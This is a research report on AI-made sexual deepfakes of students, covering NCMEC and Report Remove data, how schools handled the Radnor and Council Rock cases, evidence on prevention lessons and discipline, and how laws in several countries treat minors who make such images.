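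The confusion came from a box labelled "Generative AI" on the CyberTipline form. One company may tick it because a user generated an illegal picture, and another because it found an old photograph in a training collection. Amazon also set its matching threshold loosely, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have been CSAM. NCMEC could not check because Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

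The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) carried the Bloomberg investigation that brought this to light. NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole of 2025:

| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no information that investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to alter or engage with a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
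| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 1.5 million. Scans of training data account for about three quarters of the total. Without Amazon's reports, the total is around 400,000, about six times the total for 2024. Some of that increase may be real, but companies also changed what they looked for and when they ticked the box.

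None of the categories measures abuse by classmates, because they do not separate makers who are minors from adults, or victims in the maker's class from children elsewhere. One picture can also lead to several reports, and pictures that stay in encrypted chats may never be reported. Nudify sites are unlikely to report their own customers, so the tools students use are probably underrepresented.

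The number of AI-made images is uncertain too. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled only about 11,000. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that mainstream platforms do not systematically check whether the CSAM they report is AI-made. Still, 158,000 is small next to the 61.8 million files the CyberTipline received in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*.

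NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly targeted with AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them, which could mean a relative or coach as well as a classmate.

### Report Remove's 19%

Report Remove's figures are closer to students' experience because the reports come from young people about pictures of themselves. According to a figure that Ringrose and colleagues cite, 19% of its confirmed reports involved digitally altered pictures, including some made with AI or nudify apps. By comparison, excluding Amazon's reports, about 2% of CyberTipline reports in 2025 had a link to AI.

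The two services receive reports from different sources, so the gap does not show that British children face nearly ten times the risk. Most CyberTipline reports come from companies, which find large numbers of known pictures through automatic scanning. Report Remove receives reports from children who know that a picture of them exists and want it removed. A girl who discovers a sexual deepfake of herself may be more willing to report it than one who sent a real nude and fears blame, which would raise the share of altered images in Report Remove's figures.

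The 19% also includes pictures edited without AI, and it does not show who made them, so a nude that an adult fabricates to blackmail a teenage boy counts the same as one a classmate makes as a joke. Because the figure is a share of reports, it could rise if fewer children reported real pictures, even if the number of altered ones stayed the same. Report Remove could make the figure much more useful to schools by adding an optional question about whether the young person thinks someone at their school made the picture.

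## Evidence from schools: policies, responses and prevention lessons

A school's response to a sexual deepfake can reduce the harm or add to it. Outsiders rarely see that response because student records are private, so most of the research relies on what people say about schools. Who those people are varies a great deal between studies.

### Interviews and staff surveys

Stanford HAI concluded from interviews with 52 people that most schools are unprepared. Only one was a teacher, and none were school leaders. Most of the others worked for nonprofits, online platforms, universities or the police, or provided online training to schools. These people can compare many schools, but those who provide training may be more likely to see a need for it.

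The researchers also obtained documents from districts in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington about incidents at five schools. They chose the schools from news reports, so the documents can show how a response goes wrong but not how often. According to the brief, schools often had no plan for such an incident, were slow to follow up a tip, or concentrated on discipline and neglected the person depicted. Some failed to tell the authorities in time, possibly because of unclear laws, staff who didn't know the law, or a wish to keep the matter quiet.

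Ringrose and colleagues interviewed only six school staff and four girls. One head teacher said her school refers deepfake cases straight to the police. A principal elsewhere had used suspensions, loss of free time and mediation, but had never permanently excluded anyone for sharing a deepfake. Ringrose and colleagues contrast his approach with the head teacher's preference for permanent exclusion. However, the interviewer had asked her about a deepfake of a teacher, not a pupil, so the two approaches may be more similar than they appear.

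The same principal thought people "slightly overestimate" teenagers' technical ability, then described several cases at his own school in which students had put classmates' faces on pornographic images. The girls had received no explicit teaching about sexual deepfakes. The study is a pilot with ten participants, too few to show what is typical of British schools, but it does show that staff at different schools can treat similar conduct very differently.

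Larger surveys can measure what staff know, but not how well they act. In the summer of 2024, CDT surveyed 1,006 American teachers of grades 6 to 12, and 29% knew of a deepfake of any kind linked to their school, compared with 40% of high school students. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though it may partly reflect the younger grades included in the teachers' survey. CDT's 2025 survey found little change among teachers.

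CDT also found that about half of teachers had received training or information about AI from someone at their school in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Much of that probably covered homework and lesson planning, so the share trained to handle a sexual deepfake is likely much smaller.

In September 2024, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders, and more than half were at least somewhat concerned that students would make deepfakes of classmates or staff (Education Week, 2024). Two years later, many educators still did not know the risks well, according to the centre's latest survey, reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). Educators' knowledge is only indirect evidence of schools' readiness, because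 a teacher who knows little about deepfakes may still respond well if the school has a clear procedure.

CDT's 2024 report found that schools with past incidents were more likely to have taken action, as 404 Media noted. Stanford HAI's interviewees said that schools often teach about online exploitation only after an incident. On this evidence, staff are likely to be least prepared to help the first students depicted in deepfakes at their school.

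### Radnor High School, Pennsylvania, 2025

On the evening of 2 December 2025, boys at Radnor High School told five first-year girls that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. One boy wrote on Snapchat, "Nobody tell their parents." The girls and their parents never saw the videos. The fullest account is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026), which draws on parents' accounts and the district's replies.

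Parents emailed the school the next morning to ask for an investigation, discipline, support for their daughters and an end to any sharing. Officials say an anonymous tip line also received two reports. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day it spoke with the families. If so, it reported promptly, and the parents' complaints are mostly about what happened afterward.

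Parents had asked the school to contact them before it interviewed the girls. In *Mom, they think I'm lying* (O'Halloran, 2026), a mother says the school did not do this, and that her daughter called her in tears after the male assistant principal interviewed her one-to-one. A father says staff visibly escorted girls from class to the principal's office when the story was already widely known. Another mother told the Inquirer that the principal had called it the boys' word against her daughter's. In a text quoted in 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, one girl told her mother that the boys now denied having seen anything.

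The police did not find the videos. According to the parents, officers said the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, but the app was no longer on his phone. The parents also say the police did not subpoena the app's operator or any social media company. One mother did not believe the boy's account, because her daughter had heard that she appeared naked in the video.

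The school's messages to families made the distrust worse. An early email from the principal referred to "concerns and rumors" and promised to treat the matter with urgency (Worthington, 2025, *Radnor High School alerts families to 'inappropriate' AI video depicting students*). On 16 January the district wrote that a student had made classmates appear to "move and dance" and that no evidence given to the police had shown "anything inappropriate". A week later, the police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment. Parents say the charge came two days before the district's message, according to FOX 29's *Radnor school board faces criticism over response to AI student videos*.

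The district disputes that it neglected the girls. It says it offered a counsellor and a social worker, nobody found the alleged images, the police helped write the January message, and it can share little about minors. Outsiders cannot check most of what staff and students said in private. But the January message is hard to defend, because a fake video of a 14-year-old dancing in a thong bikini is sexual even on the boy's own account.

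The lack of images is also weaker evidence than the district suggests. In Council Rock, another Pennsylvania district, parents say police obtained images by subpoenaing Snapchat, and that the data led officers to a second boy. A subpoena might have produced nothing at Radnor, but finding no images on a phone was not a reason to doubt the girls.

### What schools must do after a report

Most American states require school staff to report suspected child sexual abuse. Stanford HAI explains why the duty may be unclear for a sexual deepfake: abuse includes using a child to produce CSAM, but the girl in a nudified photo took no part in making it. In Pennsylvania, a prosecutor decided that the law had not required Lancaster Country Day School to pass on a tip it received in November 2023, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. (Families are suing the school, which says it met its legal duties,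 according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).)

Pennsylvania has now strengthened these reporting duties. The governor signed the change in late October (Altoona Mirror, *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing*, 2026), and it takes effect after 90 days (WHP 580, *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases*, 2026). Pennsylvania House Democrats said the bill would remove guesswork for staff. The law should help where a school hesitates, as parents say Council Rock did for five days. It would not have changed much at Radnor if the district did call the authorities on the first day.

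In England, staff pass a report to the school's designated safeguarding lead, a senior staff member responsible for child protection. The UK Council for Internet Safety's advice on nudes covers both real and AI-made pictures. The council advises schools to involve the police or children's services in the more serious cases, for example when an adult is involved, someone has used coercion, or the child depicted is under 13. Schools may handle some other cases themselves. Ringrose and colleagues blame inconsistent responses on a lack of clear guidance. Some of the inconsistency may instead come from staff not knowing the guidance, or from the discretion it gives them.

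Staff in either country should avoid copying the picture. A teacher who photographs a student's screen and emails the photo to the principal has made two more copies of what may be CSAM. It is safer to write down who has the picture, which app they used and when they saw it, and to leave the image to the police. The English advice also tells staff not to ask a child to download the picture or send it to them. Schools therefore need to act on a believable account without first seeing an image, which the staff at Sixth Ward Middle School failed to do.

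American schools that receive federal money have further duties under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Under the rules issued in 2020, a school has notice of possible sexual harassment once any employee hears of it. The Title IX coordinator must then offer the student support and explain how to file a formal complaint. The student, a parent or the coordinator can file the complaint, and the school must investigate it if the allegations fall within the rules.

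Parents say Radnor told them to file their own complaints and called the incident off-campus. A school may wait for a formal complaint before it begins the full Title IX process, but Radnor's coordinator could have signed one. The location matters because the rules cover conduct in the school's own programmes and activities. They cover boys taunting a girl in a corridor about a video, but may not cover a boy making that video at home. The distinction was even less clear at Radnor, where the boy said he was using a school-issued device when he messaged friends about the app, according to 404 Media.

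In April the Radnor school board banned the non-consensual use of AI to make, change, share or ask for sexualised content of another person, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts* (2026) describes the rules that followed in May. The district can act on off-campus conduct that "materially and substantially disrupts" the school, and must consider who should sit in on an interview with a student. One board member said online harassment would almost always meet that test. A parent objected that the rules would not prevent another poor response. Having a named person who calls the parents before the first interview matters more than rules about conduct, and Radnor's new rules still leave some of that to judgement.

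### Protecting a student before the facts are settled

The order of a school's first steps can determine what evidence survives. At Council Rock, boys reported the pictures to the principal, who met with the accused boy and his father. Parents say the school did not notify the police until five days after the boys' report, and they fear the delay gave students time to delete evidence. The district says the police began investigating promptly once it notified them, but it would not discuss the timing. When a crime is likely, a school should call the police before telling the accused student what it knows.

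A police investigation may then take months, but statutory guidance in England, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, tells schools not to wait for it before they protect the children involved. In the United States, the Title IX rules generally forbid punishment before the formal process ends, but allow supportive measures from the start. A school can change timetables and order students to have no contact, as long as these measures don't unreasonably burden either side. It can also remove a student in an emergency if it assesses the individual case and finds an immediate threat to someone's health or safety.

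Parents in both Pennsylvania districts said staff told the girls they could use quiet rooms or leave lessons early to avoid the boys. The offer is well meant, but only the girls miss part of the lesson. Moving a boy to other sections of the classes he shares with the girl would inconvenience him somewhat, but it would end most of their contact in class and wouldn't require a finding that he did anything wrong. In a small school with one section of each subject, staff may have to alternate which student works elsewhere each day.

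According to a lawyer for four of the parents, the Council Rock school district agreed to transfer two boys after their court cases ended, and only after it received formal demand letters. The lawyer has an interest in making the district look slow, but the district has not published its own account of the transfer.

Privacy law limits what a school can tell other families about the boys, but it generally does not stop the school from telling the girl about measures that directly affect her, such as an order that the boy stay away from her. Privacy law also doesn't require a reassuring message. At Radnor, the district could have written that the police were investigating a report of sexualised AI videos and that it could not comment on individual students. That would have identified nobody and not suggested that the girls had invented the story.

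### Whether lessons prevent sexual deepfakes

We found no trial of a school lesson on sexual deepfakes. Stanford HAI lists whether such training works among the questions researchers still need to answer. The PSHE Association, which supports personal and health education in British schools, has already produced lesson plans with the Home Office for pupils aged about 7 to 16. Ringrose and colleagues recommend such lessons but have no data on whether they change behaviour.

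Some staff worry that lessons would advertise the tools. A teacher told Ringrose and colleagues that school leaders feared students would "go and use it". Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told the Inquirer that children might "make a beeline" for an app they had just heard about, though she thought the publicity around Grok had strengthened the case for teaching. The fear is reasonable, but it is mainly a reason to choose the content carefully. A lesson can explain consent, the law and what to do with a picture that arrives on your phone without naming or demonstrating an app.

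Older programmes against sexual harassment and dating violence provide the nearest evidence. In three large American trials, researchers assigned whole schools or classes at random to a programme or a comparison group:

| Programme | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Dates, lessons and activities on dating violence | 14 schools in North Carolina | After one month, 25% less psychological abuse and 60% less sexual violence towards dates, by students' own reports |
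| Shifting Boundaries, lessons and changes around the building | 30 middle schools in New York City | Building changes cut the frequency of sexual harassment by about a quarter to a third after six months; lessons alone did not |
| Green Dot, training for students to step in as bystanders | 26 high schools in Kentucky | About a fifth less sexual violence committed by students in the third and fourth years |

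These results are encouraging but less solid than the percentages make them appear. All three trials relied on students' own answers, and students who have just taken a course on violence may give the answers they know their teachers want. The effects of Safe Dates on behaviour had disappeared after a year, although a smaller follow-up at four years again found less violence.

A 2019 Campbell Collaboration review of 27 studies, mostly of college students, found that bystander programmes increased how often people stepped in by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, roughly 60% of participants would step in more often than the average non-participant, compared with 50% if the programmes had no effect. The gain was no longer clear after six months, and the review found no evidence that participants themselves committed fewer sexual assaults.

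The bystander approach is best suited to stopping the sharing of sexual deepfakes, because a boy who makes one alone has no bystander to stop him. Once he posts it in a group chat, every recipient can refuse to pass it on, object, or tell an adult. At Council Rock, boys told the principal. At Radnor, boys told the girls, but one tried to keep it from their parents, and others later denied what they had seen. A lesson that persuaded two of them to tell staff the same evening might have preserved the evidence.

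The building measures in Shifting Boundaries included more staff in places where students felt unsafe and temporary agreements that kept one student away from another. If these measures caused most of the reduction in harassment, a school may get more from reliable adult action than from an assembly. But corridors are easier to supervise than private chats, so the reduction would probably not carry over fully to private chats.

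A trial that measured whether a lesson stops students from making sexual deepfakes would have to be very large. If 2% of students make one and the lesson cuts that by a fifth, to 1.6%, researchers would need about 17,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned whole schools rather than individual students. Studying recipients would be easier. If the lesson raised the share who tell an adult from 30% to 40%, a trial would need about 350 recipients in each group, which means about 5,000 students per group if 7% had seen such a picture. A few dozen schools could provide that many students, and education ministries could fund the trial alongside lessons they would roll out anyway.

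Until then, schools have good reasons to teach the subject, though a single lesson may not achieve much. A lesson can answer the excuses students give for making deepfakes, let the class practise what to say in the group chat, and tell them exactly which member of staff to go to. Staff also need to practise handling reports, since a student who reports and isn't believed is unlikely to do so again.

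### Taking student photos off school websites

Schools can publish fewer pictures, but this does little to stop classmates, who have many other sources of photos. The makers of the deepfakes in the Lancaster case allegedly took photos from Instagram and TikTok as well as from the school, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026).

Removing student photos from school websites and social media makes more sense as protection against strangers than against classmates, who can take their own pictures at school. WPXI's *Man accused of taking photos from local school's social media* (2026) reports that an FBI investigation linked a Connecticut man to altered pictures of students near Pittsburgh. Schools can reduce that risk by moving close-up portraits behind a login, leaving out full names, and deleting a photo promptly when a family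 asks. Nobody seems to have measured how many sexual deepfakes these steps prevent.

A total ban also has drawbacks, since students like to see their team or play on the school's page. Schools should make it easy to opt out but shouldn't treat families who choose not to as careless.

### Suspension, expulsion and restorative meetings

Stanford HAI found no agreement on how to treat students who make or share sexual deepfakes. Some of those interviewed favoured counselling, education or a move to another school. Others rejected the idea that these students are just children making bad decisions.

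The girl in the picture has an interest in being safe, in other students knowing that the school believes her, and in not seeing the boy who made it every morning. Expulsion can provide all three. It also shows the rest of the school that staff take the matter seriously, which a private conversation doesn't. But it doesn't remove the copies on other phones, and his friends may blame her for his absence.

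A 14-year-old who makes a sexual deepfake has an interest in staying in education and in a response that fits what he did. Automatic expulsion treats a student who made one picture on a dare and deleted it the same as one who made pictures of 40 girls and sold them. It may also leave a boy at home unsupervised with his phone, or move him to a new school whose staff don't know what he did. Some students may not report a friend if they expect the harshest penalty every time. Ringrose and colleagues cite research that links zero-tolerance rules on bullying to underreporting.

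They recommend restorative approaches instead, with clear recognition of the harm. In a restorative meeting, the person who did harm hears from the person affected, and they agree on what he should do about it. For example, a boy who made a fake picture of a girl might delete every copy, name everyone he sent it to, and tell the group chat that the picture was fake and that he made it. A suspension achieves none of these things, and they may matter more to the girl than keeping him out of school for a week.

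The evidence for restorative practice in schools is modest and does not concern sexual deepfakes. A trial in 40 English secondary schools, published in *The Lancet* in 2018, combined restorative practice with lessons on social skills and student involvement in school policy. After three years, the program had slightly reduced bullying, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on aggression. In a trial in Pittsburgh, restorative practices reduced the days students lost to suspension, but middle school students' test results got worse. Neither trial can show how a restorative meeting would affect a girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her.

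Such a meeting could go badly. A girl may agree because a teacher she likes suggested it, then have to listen to the boy's excuses. A school that wants to avoid publicity may also prefer a meeting to an investigation. The two sides also need to agree roughly on what happened, which would have been impossible at Radnor, where the boy admitted to much less than the girls had heard about. The school should offer a meeting only after the boy has accepted responsibility, and the girl should be able to refuse without giving a reason or losing any protection. A trained member of staff can still do much of this work with the boy alone, or pass on a written apology if the girl wants one.

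Schools can combine restorative work with separation. A reasonable default is to immediately move the boy who made the picture out of any classes he shares with the girl it depicts, suspend him if he shared the picture or lied to protect copies of it, and require him to address what he did before he returns. Expulsion or a transfer is easier to justify when he targeted many students, threatened someone, or did it again after a warning. It is also easier to justify when the girl can't realistically attend while he is there, because he should be the one to leave.

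## Statutes: what the law says about a minor who makes a sexual deepfake

Suppose a 14-year-old boy runs a photo of a girl in his class, also 14, through a nudify app and sends the result to two friends. He has probably committed an offence in the United States, England and Wales, Spain, South Korea and the Australian state of Victoria. These places differ on whether he had already committed one before sending the picture, and on what can happen to him.

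| Place | Is making the image enough? | Age of criminal responsibility | Usual court | Sex-offender registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Under federal law, only if he meant to share it, though keeping it can be a crime; states differ | Not set in many states, 13 or lower in the rest | State juvenile court | Not required by federal standards; some states go further |
| England and Wales | Yes | 10 | Youth court | Only with at least 12 months in custody |
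| Spain | Yes, if the image counts as child pornography | 14 | Juvenile court | A non-public register, used for job checks |
| South Korea | Yes, since October 2024 | 14 | Family court, or a criminal court in serious cases | Only after a criminal conviction |
| Victoria | Yes | 12 | Children's Court | Only if the court orders it |

A child below the age of criminal responsibility can't be convicted, but social services may still intervene. In South Korea, a family court can order protective measures for children as young as 10.

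### Outside the United States

In England and Wales, an offence that covers sexual deepfakes of minors existed long before nudify apps. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, and in 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. A minor who makes such an image of a classmate commits this offence as soon as the image is made. Sending it can also break a law against sharing intimate images, including fakes, that took effect in January 2024. A newer offence of creating fake intimate images, in force since February 2026, protects only adults.

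An adult could get up to 10 years in prison under the 1978 Act. For a 14-year-old, the police can choose a community resolution or a caution, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. If he pleads guilty to a first offence, the youth court will usually make a referral order, under which he agrees a programme of work with a local panel. The court can detain a 14-year-old only if he is a persistent offender, so this boy is very unlikely to get the 12 months in custody that would put him on the sex offenders' register.

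Under Spain's Penal Code, an adult who produces child pornography faces one to five years in prison. The definition includes realistic images of a minor's sexual organs, but only if the purpose is mainly sexual, so a boy who says he made the picture as a joke could dispute the charge. Prosecutors can add an offence against the victim's moral integrity, as they did in the Almendralejo case. In less serious cases without violence, the juvenile prosecutor can drop the matter or close it after the boy makes amends. Otherwise the court can impose measures such as a warning, community service or probation. His parents share liability for any damages.

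After a wave of school cases in 2024, South Korea dropped the requirement that prosecutors prove the maker of a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. An adult can now get up to seven years in prison for making or sharing one, and up to three for knowingly keeping or watching one, so the two friends could have broken the law too. A separate law on the sexual exploitation of children sets a minimum of five years for production, if the picture meets its definition. But prosecutors can send a 14-year-old to the family court, which can order anything from lectures and community service to two years in a juvenile institution. These measures are not criminal convictions and don't lead to registration as a sex offender.

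In Victoria, producing child abuse material carries up to 10 years in prison for an adult. Since July 2023 there has also been a lesser offence of producing an intimate image, including a digitally created one, with a maximum of three years. The Children's Court can divert a child from a formal finding or order supervision or, in the worst cases, detention. The state raised its age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 12 in September 2025. Australian federal law also covers sending such images, but prosecuting someone who was under 18 at the time requires the Attorney-General's consent.

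### American federal law on altered images

The main federal law on CSAM, which still uses the term "child pornography", covered altered pictures of real children before generative AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* applies the term to any image changed so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A minor is identifiable if people can recognise the minor's face, and the prosecutor does not have to prove who the minor is.

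It is harder to say whether the picture shows sexually explicit conduct. The term covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, but not nudity alone. Courts consider factors such as the pose and the focus of the picture. If the fake shows the girl nude but standing as she did in the original photo, lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies. A fake that shows her in a sexual act clearly would.

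If the picture qualifies, prosecutors have a choice of charges under the U.S. Code. One offence covers distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor, or making one with intent to distribute it, and carries up to 15 years in prison with no minimum. The general offence of distributing CSAM also covers the messages to the two friends, and carries 5 to 20 years. For an adult, the choice of charge could determine whether probation is possible.

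A boy who made the picture only for himself would not commit either of these offences, but keeping it could count as possession, which carries up to 10 years in prison for an adult. The friends could be guilty of possession too. They have a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly deleted them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them.

Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025) describes a bill that would make it a crime to produce an altered image, even if the maker never meant to share it. The Senate passed the bill in December 2025, but the House had not acted on it by August 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

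The First Amendment is unlikely to protect the boy. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show children, because making them had harmed no real child. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026) explains that federal appeals courts have treated altered pictures of identifiable children differently. In one of the cases it cites, *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women. The court upheld his conviction for possession, although there was no evidence that he had shared the pictures.

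A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers drawings, cartoons and computer images, even if the child shown does not exist. In most cases the prosecutor must prove that the picture is obscene, meaning roughly that it appeals to a sexual interest, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. This law could apply if a student generated a sexual cartoon of a classmate that nobody would mistake for a photo.

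A 2025 ruling limits that statute slightly. A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing AI-made images of invented children, because the Constitution protects keeping obscene material privately at home. In January 2026 a judge in Florida refused to extend that protection to a phone the defendant had with him at a diner. Both defendants were adults. The protection depends on no real child being involved, so it would not cover a boy who has a fake nude of a classmate.

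### The Take It Down Act's offences

The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act made publishing intimate images a federal crime. This provision took effect on 19 May 2025, a year before the Act's 48-hour removal duty. It covers plain nudity, so it can apply to a fake nude that does not meet the federal definition of CSAM. It excludes images that do meet that definition because older laws with heavier penalties apply to them.

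If the girl is a minor, the prosecutor has to prove that the boy knowingly published a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture, and that he intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse someone. Calling it a joke may not help him if the joke was meant to humiliate her. An adult would face up to three years in prison for publishing the fake, or up to 30 months for threatening to publish one.

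The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover making a picture without showing it to anyone. It may not cover sending the picture to two friends either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act does not define "publish", so a court could decide that a direct message to one person does not count. If the word is ambiguous, judges may have to read it in the defendant's favour. However, at least one court interpreting another part of the same communications law treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the picture were posted to a chat with the whole year group.

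The Act exempts someone who reasonably shares a picture to help the person depicted, or who reports it to the police. A friend who shows the picture to a teacher to help that person should therefore be safe under the Act. The federal CSAM law has no similar exception for teachers, which is another reason for students to describe the picture to staff rather than forward it.

### Why federal prosecutors rarely charge minors

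A 14-year-old is unlikely to face the long federal sentences. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Juvenile Prosecution* describes the federal juvenile system as limited in scope and says state, local or tribal systems are usually better equipped to handle young offenders.

To bring a federal case against a minor, a senior prosecutor must personally certify one of three grounds: the state is unable or unwilling to take the case, the state lacks suitable programmes for juveniles, or there is a substantial federal interest in a violent felony or another listed offence. The department gives gun and drug crimes as examples of listed offences. A fake nude sent to two friends would rarely meet any of these conditions.

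Even then, the case would begin as a delinquency proceeding, with a closed courtroom, sealed records and no jury. If the boy was still under 18 when the judge decided what should happen to him, the judge could not order detention beyond his 21st birthday. The government can ask to move some juveniles to adult court, but a 14-year-old can generally be moved only for a short list of violent crimes.

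### How state laws differ

The boy's case would therefore almost certainly go to a state juvenile court. Counts of how many states have a suitable law vary widely:

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota Legislative Council | August 2026 | Laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM | 46 |
| National Association of Attorneys General | July 2026 | CSAM laws amended to cover generative AI expressly | At least 30 |
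| MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation | January 2026 | Bans on creating AI-generated CSAM | 28 |

*How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) gives the MultiState count. The higher figure probably includes states whose older laws on edited pictures can cover a nudified photo without mentioning AI. A state missing from the lower counts may still be able to prosecute.

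States also describe the images differently. Alabama's law covers only images "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California's covers images of a person who appears to be under 18. A crude fake might be illegal only under California's looser wording. In Washington State, a law that took effect on 11 June 2026 covers fabricated sexual images even if they depict no real child, and gives prosecutors ten years to bring charges, according to CHILD USA, a group that campaigns on child-protection law.

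States also have laws on NCII. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) finds that more than half of states have made such deepfakes a crime. Some laws only allow the person depicted to sue, instead of making it a crime. The boy could also face very different charges within one state. In North Dakota, distributing a sexual image to humiliate someone is a misdemeanour, but possessing a computer-generated image of a minor in sexual conduct is a felony. The case could therefore depend more on how the prosecutor classifies the picture than on what the boy intended.

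### Which states have a lighter track for minors

Researchers at Stanford HAI coded state bills on AI-generated CSAM and interviewed people who worked on them. They concluded that, with few exceptions, the new laws treated children only as victims and not as possible offenders. Some of the legislators and staff acknowledged that they had not really considered child offenders. The research ended in 2025, so it does not cover the most recent laws.

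South Carolina is the clearest exception, according to Mithani (2025) in *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block*. The state's law on AI-made CSAM sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling. Massachusetts directs adolescents to an education programme about the law and the effects of sexting. No complete list of states with such provisions appears to exist for 2026, and other states may still offer diversion through their ordinary juvenile courts.

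Florida is a less clear example. Mithani describes a 2025 law under which a first offence of using intimate images to harass someone is a misdemeanour, unless the offender profits from it. The lighter charge helps many teenagers, but it depends on their record and purpose rather than their age. In July 2026, Florida raised the maximum sentence for creating or sending AI-made CSAM from 5 years to 15 (The Alligator, 2026). A 14-year-old in juvenile court would not normally face that sentence, but the charge would still be a more serious felony.

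### Why laws written for adult abusers fit badly

Heavy penalties make some sense for an adult who collects or sells abuse images, but a law that sets the same range for everyone leaves prosecutors to decide how much a teenager's age matters. A law professor told Mithani that Louisiana's law sets a five-year minimum sentence regardless of the offender's age. Juvenile courts generally don't impose adult minimum sentences, so the risk is greatest for older teenagers tried as adults.

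Severe charges can also lead to no response at all. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a nonprofit that works to prevent child sexual abuse, told Mithani that most prosecutors will probably do nothing if their only alternative is an adult-style charge. The boy then gets no education or treatment, and the girl sees the authorities do nothing. This prediction is plausible, though the effect has not been measured. A lesser offence for minors would give prosecutors a more useful option.

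Registration as a sex offender is often the consequence that families fear most. American federal standards require it for juveniles only if they were at least 14 and the court found an offence comparable to aggravated sexual abuse. According to *Registration of Juvenile Offenders* (2019), by the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that oversees registration, such an offence is a sexual act involving force, a threat of serious violence, or drugging the victim or making them unconscious. Making a fake nude involves no such act, so the federal standards do not require registration for it.

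Although some states register no juveniles, others go further than federal law and have required registration for much less serious conduct. In one South Dakota case, a court ordered a 14-year-old boy to register for life over non-forcible sex with his 12-year-old girlfriend. Courts in Ohio and Pennsylvania have struck down automatic lifetime registration for juveniles. Moving to another state can also change the result. A federal court held that Nebraska could register a young person because Iowa had required it, even if Nebraska would not have registered a juvenile for the same offence in its own courts. In most states, a juvenile tried and convicted as an adult of a sex offence must register.

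Laws against CSAM can also punish the child they are meant to protect. In *In re S.K.* (2019), Maryland's highest court upheld a finding that a 16-year-old girl had distributed child pornography by sending two friends a video of herself in a consensual sexual act. The same problem can arise when teenagers use nudify apps on their own pictures, as some in Steel's survey said they had. The Take It Down Act exempts a person who publishes a fake of themselves, but the federal CSAM law does not.

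### What sexting laws did, and whether they cover AI images

More than 20 American states responded to such cases with special rules for teenagers. Some exempt pictures that teenagers exchange willingly, and others replace the felony with a small penalty or a course. Since 2016, police in England and Wales have been able to record that a child shared a sexual image but that formal action would not be in the public interest. In 2014, the Australian state of Victoria created exceptions for minors who have images of themselves or of someone close to their own age. It also introduced a lesser offence for distributing intimate images against community standards.

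An exemption based on consent does not cover the boy in the invented case, because the girl never agreed to the picture. He could receive the lesser penalties only if the law's definition of an image includes an altered one. Many sexting laws refer to a photograph or video of a person, and lawmakers wrote them with phone cameras in mind. A court may have to decide whether a nudified photo qualifies.

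Florida law can punish a minor more harshly for sharing a fake nude than a real one. Under the state's sexting law, a minor who sends another minor a nude photo can get eight hours of community service or a $60 fine for a first offence, which is not a crime. But a 2022 law made it a felony to share an altered sexual picture of someone without their consent. *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic* (Williams, 2024) describes how prosecutors used that law to charge two boys, aged 13 and 14, over AI-made images of classmates. The sociologist Anna Gjika told Williams that the boys would probably have faced a lighter punishment for sharing real pictures. Such a large difference is hard to justify, because nobody has shown that fakes do more harm.

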